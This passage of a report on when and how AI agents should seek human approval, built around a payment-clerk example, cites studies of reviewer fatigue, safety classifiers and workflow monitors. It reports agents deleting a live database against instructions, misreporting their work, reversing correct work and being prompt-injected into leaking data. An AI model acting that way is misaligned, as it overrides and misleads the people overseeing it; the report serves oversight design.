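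| How the clerk checks | Cost | Frauds caught | Asking is best if the chance that the letter is genuine is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones the supplier | $20 | All | 1.3% to 99.8% |
| Glances at the payment | $2 | 15% | 85% to 99.9% |

If the letter has a 50% chance of being genuine, the company should phone to check it or refuse to pay. A glance from the clerk isn't enough, because she would approve most of the frauds. A phone call can also be the better choice for a letter that is much more likely to be genuine. At a 99.5% chance, a glance costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $7.50, while a call costs $20 and prevents an average loss of $50. The call therefore saves $30 on average after its cost, and the glance saves $5.50.

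LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close an unwanted calendar window. It also needed only a rough probability, which it learned from about 1,000 example emails. A payment system would have to distinguish a 99.5% chance from a 99.9% one, and the rule of three gives the number of trials that takes. Another of Horvitz's principles, that an unsure program should do less but do it correctly, is easier to apply to payments. When LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it opened the right week in the calendar instead of guessing. A payment system could likewise prepare a transfer but leave the account number blank if it has changed.

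### The condition for a human gate

For an action that the system would otherwise take, the manufacturer has to compare acting with asking. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p × L. With one, it is

p × [(1 − d) × L + d × c] + h + (1 − p) × f × s

The first terms are the same as in the formula for expected loss: c is the cost of a caught error and h is the cost of a review, which should include any cost of waiting for it. The last term is new. It covers sound actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake, where f is the share of sound actions she refuses and s is the cost of each refusal. Subtracting one expected loss from the other shows that a gate is worth having if

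p × d × (L − c) > h + (1 − p) × f × s

The left side is the loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is the cost of the gate. The table applies the condition to payments with p = 0.5%, d = 15%, c = f = 0 and a review cost of $2.

| | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented per payment | $7.50 | $0.75 |
| Cost of review | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Net gain from the gate | $5.50 | −$1.25 |
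| Catch rate needed to break even | 4% | 40% |

The last row shows how precisely the manufacturer needs to know the clerk's catch rate. For the larger payments, a gate is worthwhile at every catch rate found in the experiments, which ranged from about 14% to 95%. For the smaller payments, the decision depends on her actual catch rate, so the company should either measure it or leave the gate out.

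Even a few mistaken refusals matter when errors are rare. If the clerk refuses one sound payment in 100, and each refusal costs $50 in late fees and apologies, the average cost of reviewing a payment rises by about 50 cents. Requiring approval then becomes worthwhile when an error would lose about $3,300, up from about $2,700.

L is the loss that remains after people have undone what they can. If the company can recover 80% of the money from a $10,000 error, L falls to $2,000 and the gate prevents an average loss of only $1.50 per payment, which no longer covers its cost. Making an action easier to undo can therefore remove the need for approval.

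### More requests, less attention

The condition treats d as fixed, but d depends on how many requests the clerk gets. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands after reviewing many requests, although fatigue may not explain the whole drop. If attention falls with volume, requiring approval for one more kind of action lowers the catch rate for all the others the clerk reviews.

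Suppose that 50 of the month's 500 payments are risky, with p at 0.5% and L at $10,000, and the other 450 are ordinary, with p at 0.1% and L at $1,000. The clerk catches half of the errors in the risky payments if she reviews only those, but 15% of the errors if she reviews all 500.

| What the clerk reviews | Loss from risky payments | Loss from ordinary payments | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
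| Nothing | $2,500 | $450 | $2,950 |
| Risky payments only | $1,250 | $450 | $1,700 |
| All payments | $2,125 | $383 | $2,508 |

Reviewing every payment instead of only the risky ones increases losses by about $800 a month, before counting the cost of the 450 extra reviews. Those reviews prevent $67 in losses from ordinary payments, but the clerk misses more errors in the risky ones, which adds $875 in losses. Reviewing every payment would reduce losses only if the clerk caught more than 42% of errors while reviewing all 500 payments.

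Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the same effect for agents that write and run code. Turan labelled 125 actions as safe, in need of approval or too dangerous to allow, and had an AI model give each a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored at or above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer. The AI model actually produced the scores, but the reviewer was simulated. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a fixed capacity. Each request after that lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

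| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing fewer actions made the simulated system safer at all three capacities. But Turan acknowledges that this follows from assuming a reviewer who tires, and no human data support the fatigue curve used. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, even after a break. The shares of actions reviewed that worked best in the simulation aren't useful as targets, because 83 of the 125 actions shouldn't run without approval. In the payment office, where nearly all payments are sound, the best share would probably be much lower.

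Turan also had an AI model label the actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that "ask about risky actions" is too vague a rule, though it doesn't measure how much people disagree. The manufacturer needs to define what counts as risky before it can test whether the system asks for approval at the right times.

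A tired reviewer is also a security weakness. In Turan's simulation, an attacker could hide one harmful action among many harmless ones, and the reviewer would eventually approve it. Asking the reviewer about fewer routine actions delayed that approval but did not prevent it.

The manufacturer can make good use of the clerk's limited attention by ranking its action points by the loss a review prevents per minute of her time, then adding approval gates from the top of the list. It should stop when the next gate would cost more than the losses it prevents, counting the errors she would then miss elsewhere.

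### When in the sequence to ask

A system that pays invoices in several steps could ask a clerk for approval before the first step, partway through, or just before it sends the money. Asking early can prevent wasted work, but asking later lets the clerk check more of what the system has done.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that shows its user a plan, lets the user edit it, and starts only after the user accepts it. For example, if the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official one can change the shop. Reviewing the plan corrects misunderstandings before the agent acts on them, but it can't replace a check on the account number.

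Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should ask users to check its work during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. Participants usually checked the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the error. Then they corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from that point.

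Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model that minimises the expected time to finish a task correctly. Each step has its own probability of success, and after the first error all later steps count as wrong. For every possible pair of checkpoints, the model adds up:

- the time to check the result at the second checkpoint;
- the time to find the first error, if there is one, by inspecting each step since the last checkpoint;
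- the time to correct the agent;
- the time for the agent to redo the work from the error onwards;
- the expected time for the rest of the task.

It works backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest schedule. More frequent checks take more time, but leave fewer steps to search and redo after an error.

The researchers then tested these schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Nearly all of the time saved was on tasks where the error came early. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

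The agent made an error in every task in this comparison, but the schedules were based on the assumption that it would make one in about two-thirds of tasks. The average saving would probably be smaller in practice, because checking work that has no errors only adds time.

Under the model, a very reliable system needs almost no intermediate checks. Suppose a task has ten steps, each right 99.9% of the time, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. A check after the fifth step finds an error about once in 200 tasks, and then saves the 100 seconds it would take to redo the last five steps. The average saving is half a second, plus a little time searching for the error, which is less than it takes to read the approval request. In the model, though, errors only lose time and the agent can redo any step. If the fifth step sends $10,000 to a fraudster, redoing it doesn't get the money back. Zhou and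 colleagues suggest that future versions include money and other harm, and require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

If an action can't be undone, the best time to ask for approval is usually the last point at which it can still be stopped. In the payment office, that is when the transfer is ready but hasn't gone to the bank. The clerk can then check the actual account number and amount, and one approval covers all the steps that led to them. The drawback is that if there was a misunderstanding early on, all the work after it will have been wasted. The clerk also needs enough time to check, so if the system releases transfers at four o'clock, it should send her the request in the morning.

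A check just before an action becomes irreversible can also come too late to be useful. If the system has already replaced a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, the payment will match the supplier records. The company should therefore also ask the clerk to approve the change of bank details, even though that change alone is easy to reverse.

### Choosing actions by list

The simplest way to select actions for approval is to use a fixed list. The manufacturer could require approval for every payment above $2,700 and for every payment to an account that changed in the last 90 days. These rules are easy to understand, it is easy to test whether the software follows them, and the clerk can predict how many requests she will get. But a fixed list doesn't account for context, so it would require approval for the monthly rent but not for an unexpected invoice for $2,600.

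The guard in Magentic-UI uses a list in which the developer marks each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent must ask the user first. Scrolling down a page never is, so the agent may go ahead. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, because one button opens a menu and another places an order. The guard uses a language model only for these unclear cases, to decide whether the user has to approve the proposed step.

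This means the language model doesn't handle the clearest cases, where it could only add mistakes. But Mozannar and colleagues' guard mainly sorts actions by whether someone can undo them, so the manufacturer would need to add a question about the size of the loss before a request reaches the clerk.

### Choosing actions with a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions auto mode sends to a classifier for approval. Auto mode first checks lists of allowed actions. The agent may use read-only tools without the classifier's approval. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits in their version history. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including commands to the computer and changes outside the folder. Auto mode also suspends some broad permissions users granted earlier, such as permission to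 run any script, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier's fast first stage blocks any action that might be dangerous. A slower second stage reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as harmless. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

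| | Ordinary actions blocked by mistake | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but it more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through, to 17%. That figure is imprecise because it represents about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

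In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

A classifier can also reduce the number of requests that reach a person. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would get about 480 requests instead of 100,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so the reviewer would probably catch more of the dangerous actions.

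But letting her release blocked actions could make the system less safe. If she recognised half of the 83 dangerous actions and approved the rest, she would release about 41 that the classifier had stopped. Her review would be worthwhile only if the benefit of the harmless actions she released exceeded the damage from those 41. Auto mode avoids most of this problem by sending the reason for a block back to the agent, which can look for a safer method. Auto mode involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

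Cursor, which makes the code editor involved in the PocketOS deletion, uses a similar arrangement. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier can open a script to see what it does before deciding whether the agent may run it. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions the classifier misses, so a buyer can't tell whether interruptions are rare because it judges well or because it is too lenient.

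They do describe a useful test that any company could copy. They gave the classifier the same case several times and took a split result, such as six allowed and four blocked, as a sign that their rules were unclear. The manufacturer could run the same changed account number through its own classifier ten times before relying on the answer.

### Judging the whole workflow

Some harmful actions look harmless when a reviewer sees them in isolation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains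 what the user wanted to keep private.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which sources. Before an important action, it compares the combined effect of the steps with the user's original instruction. In a test with 120 forbidden actions and 120 permitted ones, it raised an alert for 107 of the forbidden actions (89%) and five of the permitted ones. In another eight cases, it reported insufficient evidence to decide. The monitor detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on several steps, but only 16 when it had no memory of earlier steps.

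The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. This reduced the number of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 out of 120. It also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. In a stress test with attacks designed to be harder to detect, the monitor found 75% of the violations that depended on several steps, down from 86%. A miss rate measured in ordinary use is therefore too low for a system that someone is trying to deceive.

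Hossain and colleagues tested human approval by having 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which were forbidden. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% |
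| The same facts, organised around their consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. After statistical adjustment, the consequence display did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may be no better than the log.

The increase in mistaken refusals would matter in the payment office. If the clerk did as well as the people with the last display, the clerk would refuse 76% of wrong payments and 14% of sound ones. At $50 each, the mistaken refusals would add about $7 to the average cost of a payment. With p at 0.5%, the gate would prevent an average loss of $38 per payment if an error costs $10,000, but less than $4 if it costs $1,000. People would probably refuse fewer sound payments if wrong ones were rare, but they would probably also miss more of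 the wrong ones.

### Instructions and enforced gates

Instructing an agent to ask for approval does not prevent it from acting without approval if it has the access to do so. In July 2025, Fortune reported that an AI agent from Replit, which makes tools for building software, had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, and it deleted the database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

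The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost data that was still available. A company should therefore check the system that holds the data to find out whether an action is reversible, rather than rely on the agent that took it.

The freeze failed because the agent could still delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was adding automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a planning-only mode for the agent. An agent that can't access the live database during development can't delete it by mistake, even if it ignores its instructions.

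Instructions can still help. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which the work was already correct but someone falsely blamed the agent for a problem. The agents couldn't check the accusation. They should have left the work alone and asked for evidence, but many deleted or reversed the work. One agent removed a website's valid security certificate, which cut off the site's secure connection.

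The researchers tried three remedies on two models, each in four agent programs. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before it reversed finished work. The second was a gate that blocked any destructive action until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the request a second time. The third applied the same gate only when the agent's recent behaviour suggested it had accepted the accusation or overlooked evidence.

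| Remedy | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 10.8% |

The gate on irreversible actions reduced wrongful reversals by about 72%, and the written rule reduced them by 69%. The rule is easy to add and worth having, but an agent that ignores it can still do the damage. The 72% doesn't measure the effect of human judgement, because an agent could open the gate by citing evidence, without anyone's approval. Every accusation in the test was false, so Mao and colleagues could not count how often the gate would have delayed a necessary reversal.

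### When waiting for a person is the greater risk

Sometimes requiring human approval would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with automatic ground-collision avoidance. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. A pilot heading for the ground may be disoriented, or unconscious from the force of a turn, and might not answer a request for approval in time.

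Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine in such cases. It compares their expected costs, using how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, what the right and wrong decisions are worth, and how likely a failure is to begin with. Leaving out the value of correct decisions, which doesn't change the comparison here, the expected cost of each is

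P × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − P) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

where P is the probability of a failure. To see how this works for the aircraft, suppose that one low pass in 10,000 would end in a crash costing $100 million, and that an unnecessary pull-up costs $10,000 because it spoils an exercise.

| | Crashes missed | Unnecessary pull-ups | Expected cost per low pass |
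|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts alone | 2% | 0.1% | About $210 |
| The pilot must approve | 50% | None | $5,000 |

With these invented numbers, requiring approval would cost more than 20 times as much as letting the system act on its own. Requiring approval would be less expensive only if an unnecessary pull-up cost more than about $4.8 million, for instance because it risked a collision with another aircraft. The real system keeps unnecessary pull-ups rare by waiting until almost the last moment, when a pilot in control would normally have pulled up already. The pilot can also override the system.

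Knight Capital would also have benefited from an automatic response, because it was losing about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. A control that stopped the router as soon as the firm's position exceeded its limit would have acted long before anyone could approve the stop. If the control had stopped the router by mistake, the firm would have lost some business, but staff could have switched the router back on.

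The manufacturer can apply the same reasoning by letting its system stop payments without approval but requiring a person to restart them. If 40 transfers to the same new account appear within a minute, the system should hold them all, then ask the clerk whether to release them. A mistaken hold does little harm, and holding the transfers gives her time to decide before the money leaves.

### A decision table

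The table combines reversibility, loss and the time available. A loss is high if a gate would prevent more loss than the gate costs. The catch rate used to estimate this should be either measured or set deliberately low. The manufacturer should apply the table to each action point separately.

| Can someone undo an error in time? | Loss from an error | Time to decide | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
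| Yes | Low | Any | Let the system act and keep a record | Editing a private draft |
| Yes | High until someone reverses it | Hours | Require approval first | Taking the online shop offline for maintenance |
| No | Low | Any | Let the system act, with a cap on the daily total | Paying a $100 invoice to a known account |
| No | High | Hours or days | Require approval at the last reversible moment | Paying $10,000 to a new account |
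| No | High | Minutes | Hold the action automatically, then ask a person | A sudden batch of transfers to one account |
| No | High, and waiting causes it | Seconds | Let a well-tested system take the protective action, with a manual override | Pulling an aircraft up before it hits the ground |
| No | Too high to accept even once | Any | Remove the system's ability to take the action | Deleting the supplier records and their backups |

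## Designing an approval step and testing whether it works

Once the manufacturer decides its clerk must approve a $10,000 payment to a new account, it has to write the request she will see. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer forbidden requests when they saw the fullest display than when they saw a short description, so the wording and layout deserve some care.

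### What the reviewer needs

The clerk needs to see the exact action and its target: the amount, the account number and the time of the transfer. She also needs to know what happens if the payment is wrong, because a payment that nobody can recover deserves more of her time than one the company can reverse.

The approver's evidence should not come from the system she is checking. In one session observed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering food reported that it had put three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

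A correct result can be poor evidence that the system works properly. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. Similarly, a payment system that copies the account number from the latest letter will use the right account for every honest supplier. The clerk can notice the flaw only if the request shows where the number came from.

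Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took longer to decide when they saw more evidence, with a median of 16 seconds per decision for the short description and 33 seconds for the fullest display. For 50 risky payments a month, the fullest display would take about 28 minutes instead of 14, before any phone calls. For all 500 payments, it would take more than four and a half hours.

Finally, the clerk needs the authority to refuse without being penalised. If her manager judges her by the number of invoices paid on time, every refusal counts against her. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving, and that employers drop targets that discourage careful checking. The interface can also discourage her from refusing if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation.

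According to Data & Society, companies that build agents tend to give users ways to intervene but neglect the knowledge and visibility users need to intervene usefully, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what the agent did. A user who sees only the prompt may take the blame for a failure she had no real chance of preventing.

### Rewriting a payment request

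A poor request might read "Pay Northfield Packaging? Invoice matched. All checks passed." above a large green "Approve" button. It omits the account number, and the only evidence is the system's assessment of its own work. A better request for the same payment would contain the following.

| What the clerk needs | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Send $10,000 to Northfield Packaging, account 20664471, at 4 p.m. today |
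| What is unusual | This account is new. The last 14 payments went to account 31870926 |
| The effect if wrong | The bank probably can't recover the money. Paying tomorrow costs a $50 late fee |
| Where the number came from | A letter received on Monday (link to the scan) |
| Independent evidence | The supplier's phone number from the signed contract |
| What nobody has checked | Nobody has confirmed the new account with the supplier |
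| The choices | Approve, refuse, or hold until tomorrow. Without an answer, the payment stays on hold |

The phone number has to come from the contract because a fraudster's letter would give the fraudster's number. The request doesn't call the payment "verified" or "suspicious" because that would encourage the clerk to accept the label. Hossain and colleagues' fullest display likewise showed the combined effect of the agent's steps and left the reviewer to compare it with the user's original instruction.

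A single sentence about the effect may not be enough when an error passes through several documents. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with this display, the same as with a plain log. If the new account number moved from a letter to a spreadsheet and then to the supplier records, the request should show each step.

### Executing exactly what the clerk approved

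Suppose the clerk approves the payment at eleven, and the software stores her approval as "pay Northfield Packaging" but doesn't look up the bank details in the supplier records until four. If someone changes those records at three, the money goes to an account she never saw. Similarly, an agent with permission to send "report.csv" could rewrite the file before sending it.

Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the details the reviewer saw, and require another check if those details change. In work on coding agents that they cite, Wang (2026) calls the mismatch between approved and executed actions "approval laundering".

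The manufacturer can prevent it in four steps:

1. When the software creates the request, it stores the amount, account number, date and any attachments in a fixed record, and calculates a digital fingerprint of that record.
2. The clerk's screen displays the contents of this record, not the agent's description of them.
3. Her approval applies only to that fingerprint, works once and expires after a few hours.
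4. Just before sending the payment, a separate program that the agent cannot change recalculates the fingerprint from the actual transfer. If it differs, the program refuses to send the money.

European banks do something similar for online payments. Under the EU's technical standards for customer authentication, the code that authorises a payment must be specific to its amount and recipient, and changing either invalidates the code.

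### Does supervising a system make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a person supervising an agent gradually loses practice and attention and starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads well.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a system on people's approvals, those given out of habit count as evidence of good work. The system may then learn to write requests that are easy to approve rather than easy to check. So the manufacturer shouldn't let its supplier train the system on the clerk's approvals unless someone has checked a sample of them.

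Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence is about people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who reviewed its actions. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill at all. The argument is most convincing about lost practice, since a clerk who no longer pays suppliers herself obviously gets less practice at it. But the loss of skill would come from giving up the old work, so a clerk who reviewed payments in the morning and made some by hand in the afternoon might lose very little.

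Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That makes adapting harder, but not necessarily impossible. In the space-capsule experiment, students who had seen one failure were still checking nearly everything 20 correct diagnoses later.

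### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support reviewers but did not test them, and the evidence from other studies is uneven.

An approval step can have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the system's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that designs of this kind reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. However, in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three designs meant to force people to think failed, particularly among those who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

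The payment office could use a version that depends less on how alert the clerk is. She would look up the account number in the signed contract and type it in before seeing the system's number, and the software would compare the two. A forged number would then show up as a mismatch even if she suspected nothing. The check takes perhaps a minute per payment, so it suits only risky payments. A genuine change of bank would still require a phone call.

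Explanations have a weaker record. Across five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Showing the old and new account numbers side by side meets that condition, unlike three paragraphs on why the invoice appears genuine.

Another remedy is deliberate friction, meaning extra steps that slow people down or make them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. A second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

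People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who considered changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. The experiment therefore shows that some questions work better than others, but not that any of them works better than asking none. Participants rated the questions about changes as more helpful, so the manufacturer can't choose between designs by asking the clerk which one helps her.

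Rules written in advance can also work less well than hoped. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided separately whether to approve each action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

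The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the agent carried out under these rules. The rule writers also saw fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18, so fewer requests do not by themselves make people more careful. However, eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and the two arrangements differed in other ways. If the manufacturer wants a rule to protect it when the clerk is busy, the rule has to be set to "never", because "ask" leaves the decision to the clerk.

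#### A second reviewer

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether crews of two avoid automation bias better than individuals. In the experiment, 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone flew a simple simulated aircraft with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes the experiment more fully.

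The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. A message telling students to verify each instruction had no effect, and neither did training that told them they must. Only training that explained automation bias and how to avoid it helped. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, so they caught 57% of them instead of 36%. That training did not reduce omission errors.

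In the crews of two, both students watched the same screen, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Skitka discusses earlier findings that people put in less effort when they share responsibility, which could cancel the benefit of adding a second person. An independent second review might do better. If two clerks each catch 15% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 28%. The clerks would have to work without knowing each other's answers, and the company would pay for two reviews, while one phone call to the supplier would probably catch more errors.

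#### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) likewise calls for employers to organise structured practice without the system. These are sensible precautions, but there is little direct evidence that they raise approvers' catch rates. Approval fatigue may have occurred in Anthropic's experiment, which is a reason to try breaks. Practice also keeps the clerk able to pay the suppliers by hand if the system fails.

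The most promising remedy is to let people experience the system's failures. Students in the space-capsule experiment caught more errors after seeing one early failure, and Skitka's successful training described the errors people make with automation. The manufacturer should show the clerk real forged letters that the system accepted, and do so again when new kinds of fraud appear.

### Measuring the catch rate

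The manufacturer has to measure the clerk's catch rate by giving her wrong payments and counting how many she stops, because none of these remedies comes with a catch rate it can use in its calculations. Asking her how well she checks would not replace this test, since participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were often highly confident when they had missed a defect.

1. Make a copy of the payment system that looks the same to the clerk but has no connection to the bank.
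2. Have someone else prepare the errors, based on real frauds and mistakes. Include forged account changes, duplicates and wrong amounts, and confirm that the clerk could detect each one with the evidence available to her.
3. Mix the errors at random into ordinary payments, and let the clerk work at her usual pace with her usual interruptions.
4. Record whether she approves or refuses each payment, how long she takes and what evidence she opens.
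5. Calculate the catch rate, the share of sound payments refused and the median review time. Report the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

The clerk should know that the company runs such tests, but not when to expect an error. The company also has to test the software. Someone should change an account number after approval and confirm that the payment stops, then leave a request unanswered and confirm that no payment goes out.

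Suppose the clerk reviews 600 payments, 60 of them wrong, and stops 9 of the wrong ones. Her observed catch rate is 15%. Another 60 errors would probably give a somewhat different result, so the company needs an interval. Wilson's method, a standard choice for percentages from small samples, gives

[d + z²/2n ± z × √(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where d is the observed catch rate, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With d = 0.15 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 8% to 26%.

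This interval is precise enough for some decisions. In the earlier example, with an error rate of 0.5% and a review cost of $2, approval paid for itself on $10,000 payments if the clerk caught at least 4% of errors. The bottom of the interval is above that. For $1,000 payments she needed to catch 40%, and the top of the interval is well below that. The company would need a larger test only for payments of roughly $1,500 to $5,000.

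False refusals also add to the cost of each review. At $50 each, refusing 11 of the 540 sound payments (2%) would add about $1. The company would also need to look at which errors she caught. If all nine were duplicates and she missed all 15 forged account changes, her true catch rate for forgeries could be anything up to about 18%, and her average of 15% across all errors would be a poor measure of her protection against fraud.

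### Planting errors in everyday work

In this test, one payment in ten is wrong, compared with one in 200 in everyday work. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the measured catch rate of 15% is probably too high for everyday work. If the clerk's everyday catch rate were half that, the interval would become 4% to 13%, and the case for reviewing the $10,000 payments would be much weaker.

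Airports partly solve this problem with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray images of real bags. The software records whether the screener detects the threat, then displays a message that it was artificial. This lets the airport measure performance during ordinary shifts, with the usual noise and queues.

The manufacturer could plant ten wrong payments a month among the 500 real ones and have software block them even if the clerk approves them. Collecting 60 results would take six months. About 2.5% of her requests would then be wrong, which is still five times the natural rate but much closer to it than 10%. If the company plants errors permanently, the results also describe her normal job, but her catch rate may fall if it stops. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a clerk who learns to recognise the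 company's standard forgery will score well without being any better at catching real fraud.

Planted errors also make it cheaper to reward attention. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. For example, suppose the clerk values the effort of checking a payment carefully at $2, and careful checking raises her chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. A bonus for each caught error would have to be $800 to make the effort worthwhile if one payment in 200 is wrong, and $40,000 if one in 10,000 is wrong. If planted errors raise the share of wrong payments to 2.5%, a bonus of $160 is enough. The company would also have to count false refusals, or she could earn the bonus by refusing everything.

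Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planting errors, warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may misuse the data. Reviewers may also learn to meet the measure without reading the requests, for example by leaving each one open for a minute before approving it. The company should therefore use the results to change the approval step, not to punish the clerk.

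### What European law requires

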